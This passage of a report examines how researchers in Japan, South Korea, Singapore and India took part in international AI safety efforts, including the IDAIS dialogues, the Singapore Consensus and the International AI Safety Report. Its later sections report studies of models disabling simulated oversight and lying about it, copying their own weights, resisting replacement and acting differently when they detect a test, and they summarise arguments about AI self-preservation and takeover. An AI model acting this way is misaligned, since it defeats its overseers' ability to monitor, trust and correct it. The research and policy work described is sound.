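The organisers of the red lines call deliberately left the lines undefined. They say scientists and diplomats should work out the details, but they offer examples, such as keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons and banning systems that people cannot shut down immediately. For enforcement, they propose a treaty, national laws with licences and audits, and an inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. They point out that the Chemical Weapons Convention led to the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons.

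The comparison answers the objection about enforcement better than the one about vagueness. Even on enforcement it is limited, because inspectors can weigh a chemical stockpile, while anyone with access to an AI model's files can copy them. Leaving the red lines undefined probably helped to attract both OpenAI's chief scientist and several Chinese deans, but it also means that they may not want the same things banned. The organisers had hoped that states would endorse a first set of red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026, and their deadline for an agreement is now less than three months away.

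"Pacing the Frontier" addresses the prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline, in which a lab that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. The blogger thezvi argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that companies and governments must prepare to cooperate before a slowdown becomes necessary, because if they wait, they will be unable to coordinate or will have to use much worse methods. OpenAI endorsed the effort and said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

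Researchers in the four countries had a more practical reason not to sign some of these texts. The pause letter was aimed mainly at a few labs abroad and the employees' letter at the US government, and a professor in Seoul or Kanpur has little influence over either. The red lines call, however, addresses all governments, including the professor's own.

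## Who takes part in the international dialogues between scientists?

Two people with posts in one of the four countries, both in Singapore, signed a statement at the first four meetings of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The Singapore Consensus, which Singapore's government organises, had more contributors from the four countries, with 25 in 2025 and 33 in 2026.

None of the 26 people in the four countries whose names appear on the extinction statement or the early pause list took part in either dialogue series. Mohan Kankanhalli of Singapore and Akiko Murakami of Japan, neither of whom is on the extinction statement, contributed to the Singapore Consensus in 2025. Unlike the letters, both series are by invitation, and their organisers had different reasons for inviting people.

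### Who convenes the International Dialogues

The dialogues had taken place five times by the summer of 2026, most recently at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April. The Safe AI Forum runs them with a different partner almost every time. The Berggruen Institute, a think tank based in Los Angeles, helped host the Venice meeting. The partners in Shanghai were the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, whose dean, Andrew Yao, is one of the four founders of the series. An AI governance group at Oxford University co-hosted the London meeting.

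Employees of the hosts also sign the statements, including five of the 31 signatories in Venice. Some of the other signatories are not scientists, such as Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, who signed in Venice, and the chairman of a Chinese investment firm, who signed in Beijing.

| Dialogue | Signatories | In mainland China | In Singapore | In Japan, South Korea or India | Elsewhere |
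|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | 19 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 24 | 13 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Venice, September 2024 | 31 | 11 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | 32 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 17 |

These counts come from the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*. Fu Ying, a former Chinese diplomat listed without a post, is counted under China. Another version of the page credits one or two more people with each of the first three statements, but none of them works in any of the four countries.

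The London participants are harder to identify. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) mentions the four founders and "numerous other prominent AI researchers worldwide". Someone from Japan or India could be among them, so the total of two covers only the first four meetings.

### What the signatories said about extreme risk

The Oxford and Beijing statements are the most explicit. The Oxford signatories warned of a serious risk that future AI systems "may escape human control altogether" and said they believed AI may pose an existential risk. They also listed nearer dangers, such as misinformation and AI helping terrorists to get weapons of mass destruction. The text appears in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Stuart Russell founded at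 Berkeley.

Five months later, in Beijing, the group wrote of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", as Silicon UK reported. They proposed red lines for AI developers. Under these, no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, unduly increase its own power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, deceive its creators, or carry out cyberattacks.

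The signatories in Venice warned that losing control of AI, or its malicious use, could be catastrophic for all of humanity, but most of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* is about institutions. They wanted international agreements on emergency preparedness, a framework for proving that advanced systems are safe, and money for research into how to check claims by developers and states. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, in the Berggruen Institute's magazine Noema, explains how the safety framework would work. Developers would have to show their own country's authorities that a system won't cross red lines such as those set at the Beijing dialogue, and states could make access to their markets depend on compliance.

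The Shanghai meeting focused on deception. Its signatories cited case studies and said that some systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They called for mandatory safety testing before and after release, red lines that an international body could help verify, and systems that are safe by design.

The London declaration is mainly about people misusing AI. Its signatories expected that non-state actors with very little capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and that biological misuse would follow. Near the end, they say the trouble in cybersecurity should serve as a warning about wider risks, including loss of control. The full text is in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), from Tsinghua AIR, the institute that Ya-Qin Zhang founded.

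Tsinghua AIR published the declaration in English and in an official Chinese translation, but the two versions give different estimates of what is at risk. The English version says trillions of dollars and millions of lives, while the Chinese version says hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. This may be only a translation error, but signatories may have read different estimates.

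So the later statements focus less on human survival and more on dangers that people can already measure. This doesn't necessarily mean the scientists became less worried. They presented the Beijing and Shanghai statements to senior Chinese officials and company executives, and an official can do more about a vulnerable power grid than about a risk to human survival. The evidence had also changed, since the Shanghai group could point to examples of deception in existing models. However, the Oxford and Beijing statements are much better evidence than the London one for counting people who have publicly acknowledged existential risk.

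### The two signatories from Singapore

Kwok-Yan Lam signed the IDAIS statements in Beijing and Venice. IDAIS lists him as executive director of both the Digital Trust Centre and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, and as a professor of computer science and associate vice-president at Nanyang Technological University. These are probably not the titles he held when he signed in Beijing, because that list seems to have been updated later. It describes Geoffrey Hinton as a Nobel Prize winner, and he won the prize seven months after the meeting.

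Singapore designated the Digital Trust Centre as its AI safety institute in May 2024. Lam therefore signed the stronger statement, in March, as head of a state-funded university research centre, and the Venice statement as head of a national institute. He is the clearest example of a senior figure in the four countries who signed a statement containing the words "existential risks" after discussing the text with other scientists. His later appointment suggests that signing did not damage his standing with his government.

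Ong Chen Hui, the other signatory, is an assistant chief executive of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and signed only the Venice statement. Like Lam, she counts as both an expert and part of the state, so neither signature is good evidence of a gap between experts and the state. If anything, the two signatures suggest that in 2024 Singapore was willing to let people in such positions sign a statement about AI catastrophe.

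Neither of them signed in Shanghai. They may have declined, had other plans or received no invitation.

### Why the format leaves most countries out

Over the first four meetings, 58 different people signed at least one statement. Of these, 25 were affiliated with institutions in mainland China and 31 with institutions in Europe or North America or with the Paris-based OECD. The other two were Lam and Ong. Nobody from Japan, South Korea or India signed, but their absence is not unusual, since nobody from Australia, Africa, Latin America or the Middle East signed either.

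The founders, two of whom work in the West and two in China, built the series to connect scientists from both places. The headline of the first statement referred to scientists "from China and the West". Noema presents the dialogues as an exchange between China and the West modelled on Pugwash, the conferences where Soviet and Western scientists discussed nuclear weapons during the Cold War. The most useful participants in this format are people whom officials in Washington or Beijing will listen to. A leading roboticist from Tokyo might be just as worried and knowledgeable, but would bring neither government closer to an agreement.

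The meetings are also small, and many of the same people return. Of the 32 signatories in Shanghai, 21 had signed an earlier statement. Eight of the 11 newcomers worked in mainland China and the other three in the West. Returning participants already know one another's positions, which makes it easier to agree on difficult wording within three or four days, but they take up places that could have gone to people from new countries.

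Singapore fits this format better than the other three countries because it has close ties with both the United States and China, and many of its researchers can work in English and Mandarin. The programme may also have mattered. One session in Venice was about AI safety institutes, which would explain why the organisers wanted the head of one. But Japan had already set up its own institute by then, so this can't be the whole explanation. Its director may have declined an invitation or never received one.

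The signatories in London said that the leading AI jurisdictions, "the US and China in particular", had a special responsibility to coordinate. They also included other jurisdictions with significant capabilities in developing, deploying or evaluating AI. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India could all claim to be among these, so the case for inviting their scientists is getting stronger.

### How Singapore organises its consensus

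Singapore held its first International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety in April 2025 and its second on 18–19 May 2026. Each produced an edition of the Singapore Consensus. IMDA says countries must cooperate to make the best use of limited resources and keep AI systems aligned with human intentions.

The first exchange carried extra weight among researchers who worry about extreme risks because it followed the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The United States and Britain refused to sign a joint declaration there (Davies, 2025), and many safety researchers thought the French hosts had neglected the dangers of AI in favour of its economic benefits. Max Tegmark, one of the organisers in Singapore, told AFP that "the mood was exactly the opposite of Paris" (*Researchers reboot push for AI safety after Paris summit bust*, The Star, 2025).

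Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, which ran the secretariat for the 2026 exchange with IMDA and Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organisation. Seven people connected with the institute appear in the 2026 edition, more than the total from Japan, South Korea and India. IMDA is a regulator that wants companies to adopt AI with confidence, while the institute is a campaign group that wants to stop superintelligence. Their collaboration probably makes the guest list broader than either would have produced alone, but the list isn't a random sample of AI researchers.

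The two series are also linked. Three of the four founders of the International Dialogues sat on the committee that drafted the 2025 edition, and all four sat on the 14-member steering committee in 2026. The 2026 committee also included Kankanhalli, Luke Ong of Nanyang Technological University and Lee Wan Sie of IMDA, all from Singapore. Neither committee had a member from Japan, South Korea or India.

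Song and colleagues explain that the committee's 2025 draft combined proposals from the *International AI Safety Report* with research agendas by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Britain's AI safety institute and others.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) updated this text for the second edition. Stephen Casper of Harvard, Sören Mindermann of Cambridge and Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI led the writing, and the steering committee and the participants again commented on drafts. In both years, researchers from Tokyo, Seoul or Delhi could change the text, but other people had already decided what the first draft would say.

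### Who contributed from the four countries

| Country | Type of employer | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Universities | 6 | 12 |
| Singapore | Ministries and regulators | 7 | 8 |
| Singapore | AI safety institute | 1 | 0 |
| Singapore | Public research agencies and programmes | 2 | 1 |
| Singapore | Companies | 3 | 3 |
| Singapore | Non-profits | 2 | 4 |
| Japan | AI safety institute | 2 | 1 |
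| South Korea | AI safety institute | 2 | 2 |
| India | Ministry | 0 | 1 |
| India | Non-profit | 0 | 1 |
| **Four countries together** | | **25** | **33** |
| Mainland China | All types | 15 | 21 |
| All contributors | All types | 113 | 114 |

The totals include committee members and writers, and each total counts a person only once. They leave out five people who appear in 2026 only as members of the secretariat, three of them from IMDA, because the 2025 edition has no such category. Some country assignments are debatable. Hongjiang Zhang is counted under Singapore in 2025, and Ying Shao Wei is counted in both years under NCS, the Singaporean technology company he worked for in 2025. Changing either assignment would change a total by one.

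Singapore supplied 21 of the 25 contributors in 2025 and 28 of the 33 in 2026, mostly because it was the host. Its professors can attend without a flight or a hotel, unlike a professor in Kyoto. The number from Singapore's universities doubled in a year. The newcomers include Sun Jun and Pradeep Varakantham of Singapore Management University and Tan Zhi Xuan of the National University of Singapore. This growth is the best sign in either series of interest among academics who aren't officials, though some may simply have been invited for the first time.

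No contributor to either edition lists an affiliation with a university or company in Japan, South Korea or India. In 2025, Murakami and Hiromu Kitamura came from Japan's AI safety institute, and Kihyuk Nam and Taewhi Lee came from South Korea's. None of the four contributed in 2026, when Yuma Kurihara represented the Japanese institute, and Kim Myuhng Joo and Shinyuk Kang represented the Korean one. (Yuma Kurihara is not Satoshi Kurihara, the Keio professor who signed the extinction statement.) By contrast, 12 of Singapore's 21 contributors from 2025 returned in 2026.

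All the names changed but the institutions stayed the same, which suggests that the institutes hold the places and decide whom to send. Kim only partly fits the description of contributors as civil servants. He was a university professor of information security before he became director of the Korean institute, though he attended on the institute's behalf.

India had no contributors to the first edition and two to the second. Abhishek Aggarwal works for the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. Urvashi Aneja runs Digital Futures Lab, a research group in Goa that also supports the call for red lines. She is the only contributor from the three countries in either edition who doesn't work for a government or a government-backed institute. No one from an Indian university contributed to either edition.

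The Chinese delegation has included both academics and people from companies, so the format doesn't exclude either group. In 2025 its members came from universities, laboratories and a non-profit, with eight from Tsinghua. In 2026 the list also included people from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei and the start-up RealAI. Samsung, Naver, Sony and Infosys had nobody on the list in either year. Perhaps nobody invited them, but Chinese companies also have more reason to attend, because several of them release frontier models and the 2026 edition deals at length with models that anyone can download.

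### Research priorities and loss of control

The 2025 edition divides research into three areas. Assessment covers measuring how likely and how severe a harm is. Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it accordingly and verifying the result. Control covers monitoring a system after release and intervening when it misbehaves. The 2026 edition adds a fourth area, societal resilience, which was a short part of control in 2025. It explains that the growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. A companion report covers the risks of AI agents, which take actions with little supervision.

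Both editions treat loss of control as a subject for risk assessment, including cases where people passively hand over control and cases where systems actively resist it. Both also conclude that systems at the time were not capable enough to cause a loss of control, although some had used limited abilities of this kind in tests, for example to avoid being replaced.

In 2025 Song and colleagues followed this by openly acknowledging that experts disagree. Drawing on the *International AI Safety Report*, they noted that some experts find loss of control within several years implausible, others think it likely, and others see a modest chance that deserves attention because the stakes are so high. They quoted the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement in full, but only as an example of this range of opinion. They concluded that the field needs better assessment methods.

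The corresponding part of the 2026 edition omits the passage on disagreement and the quotation. It instead describes experiments on the separate abilities a system would need to escape control, such as copying itself, resisting shutdown and improving the software around it. It adds that these results concern individual abilities and do not show that current systems could cause a full loss of control. It still describes the assessment of this risk as more a matter of prediction than an empirical science.

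In other passages, the writers express more alarm than appears anywhere in the 2025 discussion of the subject. They mention agents that earn cryptocurrency to cover their own running costs, and report "credible fears" among scientists that some AI systems may soon become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace". They also warn that people could lose control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous agents, or gradually, as AI gains economic, cultural and political influence.

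Testing has also become harder because some models can now recognise a test and behave differently. When the British group Apollo Research evaluated Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model stated so often that it was probably in a test that Apollo could not treat the results as reliable evidence of its alignment. AI companies also increasingly use AI to supervise other AI. The 2026 edition therefore calls for tests that still work when a model infers that it may be in one, ways to verify the AI supervisors, clear red lines on abilities that undermine control, and measurements of how far companies have automated their own research.

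This last request is close to regulation, because the writers also want outside authorities to know when a company internally uses a system that exceeds a legal threshold. They say the consensus is "not a policy document", but the text that contributors worked on in 2026 has more consequences for policy than its predecessor.

### Do contributors endorse the whole text?

Contributors may comment on a draft but do not sign anything. The writers then combine what they regard as "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers". Neither edition describes a vote, a final approval by each contributor or a way to record dissent.

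Singapore has described the result in different ways. On its page for the 2025 conference, the Singapore AI Safety Institute said the aim was to show "substantial consensus" on the important areas of research, which allows for some disagreement. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article giving Singapore's perspective on the OECD's AI site, goes further and attributes the priorities to more than 100 experts. The first description fits the procedure better, because some of those experts may have commented on only one paragraph and others on none.

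Presumably neither Aggarwal nor Kurihara objected to loss of control as a research topic strongly enough to keep their name off the list. For an official, even this is informative, because a ministry that considered the whole subject science fiction would probably not have sent anyone. But being listed does not show that either of them agrees with the 2026 edition's claim that a major AI-assisted biological attack may be possible within months or years.

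It is also unclear whether Aggarwal represented his ministry or only himself, because the contributor pages of the 2026 edition no longer include the disclaimer that contributors speak for themselves.

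## Who worked on the International AI Safety Report?

Five people with posts in the four countries have worked on the *International AI Safety Report*, the review of scientific evidence that Yoshua Bengio chairs. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India each nominated one member of its advisory panel, and the same four people have served through all three editions. The fifth, Alice Oh of KAIST, was a senior adviser on the first two editions and is the only one of the five who signed the extinction statement. Apart from Bengio, 50 people have written the report or led its writing, and none had an affiliation in the four countries.

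| Edition | Panel nominees | Senior adviser | Writers | Reviewing organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | Kitano, Lee, Wong, Ravindran | Oh | None | None |
| First full edition, January 2025 | Same four | Oh | None | None |
| Second edition, February 2026 | Same four | None | None | Naver, LG AI Research, NASSCOM, Digital Futures Lab |

### Who controls the text

Bengio is ultimately responsible for the report. Under him, Sören Mindermann and Daniel Privitera were the lead writers of the January 2025 edition, and Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl were the lead writers in 2026. The senior advisers and the panel comment on drafts.

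The panel seems to have had a little more influence at the start. In his foreword to the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) thanked the panel's members for first shaping the scope and later commenting on the full draft. By October 2025, when Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) published *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the first of two short updates between editions, the panel's stated role was only to give technical feedback. Its stated role was the same in 2026.

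Under the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles and procedures*, the chair and the secretariat try to get the panel to agree. If they fail, the chair decides. Members then see a near-final version, and the report can note views that still differ. The interim edition has a section called "Differing views", but the contents page of the January 2025 edition lists no such section. A nominee who found the pages on loss of control alarmist could therefore ask for a note of disagreement but could not remove the pages.

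The secretariat's staff come from Britain's AI Security Institute and from Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. They collect the panel's comments, coordinate the resulting edits and advise Bengio on making the report suitable for policymakers. The UK government (2025) has agreed to provide the secretariat until the report has a long-term international host. Bengio wrote that Britain had accepted the writers' complete independence, and there is no sign that it broke this promise. Still, the British government has closer contact with the text than any ministry in Tokyo or Delhi.

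The summary of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes the nominees sound more powerful than they were. It credits more than 100 "independent experts", including the panel, with full discretion over the content, which is hard to reconcile with the panel giving only technical feedback. The January 2025 wording was more careful, because it gave discretion to the experts "writing this report". "Independent" is also an odd word for the Singaporean nominee, who works for a regulator.

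### The four nominees

When the UK government announced the panel in February 2024, it also published guiding principles inspired by bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries for policymakers line by line, but they have no such power over Bengio's report.

Japan nominated Hiroaki Kitano, the executive deputy president and chief technology officer of Sony Group. He is also a scientist and helped found RoboCup, the robot football tournament. In the January 2025 edition, only the Japanese, Mexican and Philippine nominees came from companies, while more than half of the 30 countries nominated someone from a ministry, agency or other state body.

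South Korea's nominee, Lee Kyoung Mu, is an academic who works on computer vision. The interim edition and the January 2025 edition both place him in the electrical and computer engineering department of Seoul National University. The UK government's list of July 2025 wrongly describes him as technical adviser to the "Honourable Minister of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy", a ministerial post that exists in Nigeria but not in South Korea. Nigeria's nominee, Olubunmi Ajala, has the same title on that list, so somebody almost certainly copied it into Lee's row by mistake.

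Denise Wong, who represented Singapore, is an assistant chief executive of IMDA in its data innovation and protection group. Her IMDA colleague Ong Chen Hui signed the Venice statement.

India chose Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the school of data science and AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. He works on responsible AI and deep reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error.

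The 2026 edition lists all four as authors, so they were still on the panel when it came out in February. Of the 30 countries on the interim panel, 23 had the same nominee in 2026. The 2026 edition lists no American nominee, although a lawyer from the US Commerce Department was on the July 2025 list. That would explain why Bengio and colleagues count 29 nominating countries and not 30.

A nominee may also do work that no list records. According to Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’*, Ciarán Seoighe, who represented Ireland on the first two editions, said he acted as a conduit between the report and Ireland's AI experts, naming three professors. If Wong or Kitano did the same, researchers in Singapore or Japan may have influenced the report without appearing in it.

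The panel's members are supposed to promote the findings at home, but in South Korea the AI safety institute has taken on much of that work. Its director, Kim Myuhng Joo, said at an event in Seoul on 15 May 2026 that a Korean edition was in preparation. It would fit 26 domestic cases into the report's framework, in areas such as misuse, technical safeguards and AI systems that make things up. The Korea Development Institute (KDI), a government think tank, helped organise the event. KDI's *‘2026 International AI Safety Report’ Presentation and Discussion Event Held* does not list Lee among the speakers. KDI mentions no case about loss of control, but it names only some of the areas.

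### Senior advisers and writers

Oh's name was already missing from the list of senior advisers in the October 2025 update. Her absence is weak evidence of a dispute over the content, because nine of the 32 advisers from January 2025 had left the list by then, including Percy Liang of Stanford and Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas of the International Monetary Fund. One of the nine, Edward Felten of Princeton, returned in 2026. After Oh left, every named contributor from the four countries had been chosen by a government.

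Vidushi Marda, an Indian lawyer who has been a senior adviser on every edition, might be an exception. Her listed affiliation was first REAL ML and has been AI Collaborative since January 2025, and neither is listed with a country. AI Collaborative is part of the Omidyar Group, an American philanthropic network, so under the rule for organisations without a listed country she counts toward the United States, wherever she lives. Counting her under India instead would raise the total for the four countries from five to six.

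The report's writers come mostly from universities and research groups in North America and Europe. Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) list nobody from the four countries on the team for the second update, in November. Yejin Choi, who helped write the first two editions, studied at Seoul National University but built her career in the United States. Bengio's team probably recruited people it already knew, as most such projects do.

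That would also help explain why China was better represented. Its nominee to the panel, Yi Zeng, signed the extinction statement. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, who helped found the dialogues with Bengio, have advised on all three editions. Kwan Yee Ng has been a writer on all three, and represented the Beijing organisation Concordia AI on the first two. Japan, Singapore and India have had only their panel nominees.

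### Reviewers from industry and civil society

The organisations that the secretariat thanked for comments on the interim edition were all based in Britain. The reviewers of the January 2025 edition were more international. The UK government listed 19 civil-society reviewers and 14 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and China's Zhipu. The list included at least one organisation from each of Australia, New Zealand, Israel and Türkiye, but none from Japan, South Korea, Singapore or India.

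In 2026 they had at least four, two Korean and two Indian. Naver, which runs South Korea's largest search engine, and LG AI Research both build their own language models. NASSCOM is the trade association of India's technology industry, and Digital Futures Lab is Urvashi Aneja's research group in Goa.

The two Korean companies are the most interesting additions because they develop the kind of system the report is about. Bengio and colleagues use LG's EXAONE 4.0 as an example of a general-purpose language model. But the companies' comments might have come from a chief scientist or a public-affairs office, and might have concerned one paragraph about the company's own product.

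Ministers have also written forewords to the report, usually because their country was hosting an AI summit. South Korea's science minister wrote one for the interim edition, which Bengio presented at the Seoul summit, and India's Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote one in 2026.

### What the 2026 edition says about loss of control

The contributors put their names to a report that is worded much more cautiously than the extinction statement. In discussing loss of control, Bengio and colleagues concentrate on cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They report that some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others don't, because they think that AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues don't take a side, and they attribute the disagreement to different assumptions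 about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and how people will deploy them.

Those same conditions would also have to coincide for people to lose control. A system would need to be able to undermine oversight, including by carrying out long plans and continuing to run when people try to shut it down. It would need a tendency to use that capability harmfully, either because somebody directed it to or because it was misaligned, meaning that its behaviour conflicted with what people intended. And people would have to deploy it where it had enough access and permissions to do damage, such as in a power grid or a cloud-computing platform.

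Misalignment can come from ordinary training mistakes. In one experiment researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. In another, feedback from human evaluators made systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers.

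The evidence on capability was mixed. In a laboratory, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. In at least one study, a model copied to a new server the code and weights that researchers had presented as its own. But agents failed reliably on longer tasks and lost track of their progress, and models could not dependably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. Bengio and colleagues reached the same conclusion as the Singapore Consensus, that systems at the time could not cause a loss of control, though the relevant capabilities were improving. Their evidence was published before December 2025, so the conclusion predates the escape of OpenAI's agents in 2026.

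Bengio and colleagues say governments have difficulty preparing for a risk whose likelihood, nature and timing are uncertain. They do not recommend a pause or a ban.

A few sentences in the report are written on behalf of everyone who worked on it. In the interim and January 2025 editions, the contributors, including Kitano, Lee, Wong, Ravindran and Oh, jointly say that they continue to disagree on questions "minor and major", that they consider the project essential and that "the stakes are high". The 2026 edition has a weaker equivalent, in which the contributors say only that they share the belief that constructive and transparent scientific discussion is necessary for people to benefit from AI and reduce its risks. Neither version commits anyone to the view that extinction is likely, or even possible.

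### The United Nations panel

The UN's *Panel Members* lists the 40 members of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, including one from each of the four countries. Only Ravindran is also on the panel that advises Bengio.

| Country | Member | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Yutaka Matsuo | Professor, University of Tokyo; chair of the government's expert committee on AI strategy |
| South Korea | Juho Kim | Associate professor, KAIST |
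| Singapore | Leslie Teo | Senior director of AI products, AI Singapore |
| India | Balaraman Ravindran | Founding head, Centre for Responsible AI, Indian Institute of Technology Madras |

None of the four signed the extinction statement or appears on the early pause list. Kim works in the same school of computing as Oh and studies how people interact with AI systems. Teo leads the development of SEA-LION, an open-source language model for Southeast Asia, and was formerly chief economist of GIC, one of Singapore's sovereign wealth funds. Matsuo has the closest ties to government policy.

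The General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025. The Secretary-General announced his 40 candidates on 4 February 2026, and the Assembly's appointments run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, as IISD reported. The members therefore have a different standing from the nominees on Bengio's panel, whom their governments chose directly, although governments did vote on the appointments. The Korea Times (2026) learned of Kim's selection from the foreign ministry in Seoul. South Korea also joined a European Union statement welcoming the panel, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

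The UN panel has a much wider remit than Bengio's *International AI Safety Report*, which covers only general-purpose AI and concentrates on its risks. The panel's annual report is to cover the opportunities and impacts of AI as well as the risks, according to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington. It will go to a UN dialogue on AI governance. But the panel must keep to the non-military domain, so it cannot cover autonomous weapons.

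The panel's members include specialists in children's rights, digital health and video games, reflecting its wider remit. A member could spend a full term working on little besides crop forecasts or hospital software. But the panel is unlikely to neglect extreme risks, because its co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, who announced the call for red lines at the UN.

The UN also appears to assign members to countries by nationality. Hoda Heidari counts for Iran although she works at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh, and Adji Bousso Dieng counts for Senegal although she works at Princeton. Counting by affiliation would give the same totals for the four countries, because Matsuo, Kim, Teo and Ravindran all work in their home countries and no other member has a post in any of the four.

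## What do the scientists themselves say about extinction risk?

Hiroshi Yamakawa, who signed the extinction statement, thinks people will probably fail to control superintelligence and should prepare to live alongside it. Koichi Takahashi, another signatory, has worked out what a single AI would need in order to dominate the world, and the conditions are hard to meet. A third signatory, Ryota Kanai, has warned that ill-judged talk of an AI threat could hold back useful technology.

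All three are involved in the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a Japanese non-profit that Takahashi chairs, Kanai co-founded and Yamakawa helps to direct. *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan*, a set of slides by Takahashi (2024), also lists Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, as an outside adviser. So three of the eight Japanese signatures come from one small circle with a direct link to the organisation that published the statement, though the link may be more recent than the signatures.

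Satoshi Kurihara, Dae-Shik Kim, Alice Oh, Jinwoo Shin, Harold Soh, Shrisha Rao and Hema Murthy signed the same sentence, but the Center for AI Safety published only their job titles, not their reasons for signing. They may have explained their reasons in lectures or the local press, but those reasons can't be inferred from Yamakawa's argument. The same caution applies to the panel nominees Hiroaki Kitano and Balaraman Ravindran. In Beijing, Kwok-Yan Lam signed a text about existential risks, but it was a joint text with 23 other signatories.

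### Why Yamakawa expects control to fail

Yamakawa is a principal researcher at the University of Tokyo. On 20 June 2024 Yamakawa (2024), in *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches*, set out his case in English. It runs roughly like this:

1. Superintelligence will very probably arrive, because the technology is advancing quickly and halting it would be difficult.
2. Any superintelligence that lasts will want to preserve its own software and the hardware that runs it.
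3. It will probably put that aim first and the interests of people second, which could be devastating for humanity.
4. Research on machine ethics and on giving AI human values is useful, but it won't be enough to control such a system fully.
5. Some researchers should therefore assume that control has failed and ask how people could survive anyway.

The second step relies on a hypothesis called instrumental convergence, which Yamakawa takes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Under this hypothesis, almost any goal gives a system reasons to gather resources and to stay switched on, because it can't achieve anything once it stops running. People could therefore end up in an AI's way even if nobody built it to be hostile.

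Yamakawa has since called this danger "betrayal", as when an AI pushes humanity aside because people might shut it down. At a public event in Tokyo on 15 July 2025, he distinguished it from deliberate misuse, such as a criminal using AI to attack a hospital, according to the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*.

His tone also seems to have hardened. In 2024 he said that superintelligence might take more than 100 years, that humanity might decide to stop, or that somebody might find a revolutionary way to control it. According to the organisers' summary of the 2025 event, he called superintelligence an unavoidable reality because AI had begun to speed up AI development, though their wording may be blunter than his.

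He treats extinction as possible but not certain. In *Investigating Alternative Futures*, an essay he translated from Japanese, he describes five possible worlds. People do tolerably well in two of them, one where the status quo continues and one where a benevolent superintelligence manages humanity. In the other three, human survival would be difficult or impossible. The outcome depends on how people develop, deploy and control the AI system, and on its ethical nature and purpose.

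The weakest part of the argument is the claim that self-preservation leads to disaster. A system that wants to survive has a reason to harm people only if they threaten it or use something it needs, and it has a reason to protect them if it depends on them. Power stations, chip factories and mines need human workers. Yamakawa (2024) estimated in a July preprint that, starting from current technology, AI might need more than a century to become able to keep itself going without any human help.

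Yamakawa's estimate is not solid enough to be reassuring, because he got it by asking large language models to judge how hard each of the necessary technologies would be. He also found that human assistance could shorten the process considerably, and companies are already keen to automate factories and power grids. An AI that depends on human labour might not need all eight billion people. Yamakawa lists the point at which a superintelligence would no longer need humans as a topic for research.

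In *Possibility of Superintelligence possessing Universal Altruism*, Yamakawa (2024) looks for a more hopeful answer in the AI's own values, asking whether a superintelligence might care about every sentient being, even those of no use to it. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that a system can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal, which is a reason not to expect such altruism to arise by itself. Yamakawa accepts this difficulty and treats such altruism as something to study and encourage, for example by simulating societies of AI agents to see what ethics they develop.

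### Living beside a superintelligence

Yamakawa calls his field post-singularity symbiosis. The singularity is the point when AI overtakes human intelligence and changes the world in ways nobody can predict. He divides the work into understanding a superintelligence, influencing it, and helping people adapt. Much of the last part is about ordinary life, such as what people would live for if nobody needed their labour and how they could pass on their culture.

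Yamakawa also suggests considering weapons against a superintelligence, such as a switch that sets off electromagnetic pulses around the world to destroy electronics, or bluffing it into believing in kill switches that don't exist. He warns that such measures could destroy trust between humans and the AI. The bluff has a more basic problem, because he described it on a public website that any future AI could read. He also suggests settling in space, but concedes that this might not help against a superintelligence that wanted to harm people.

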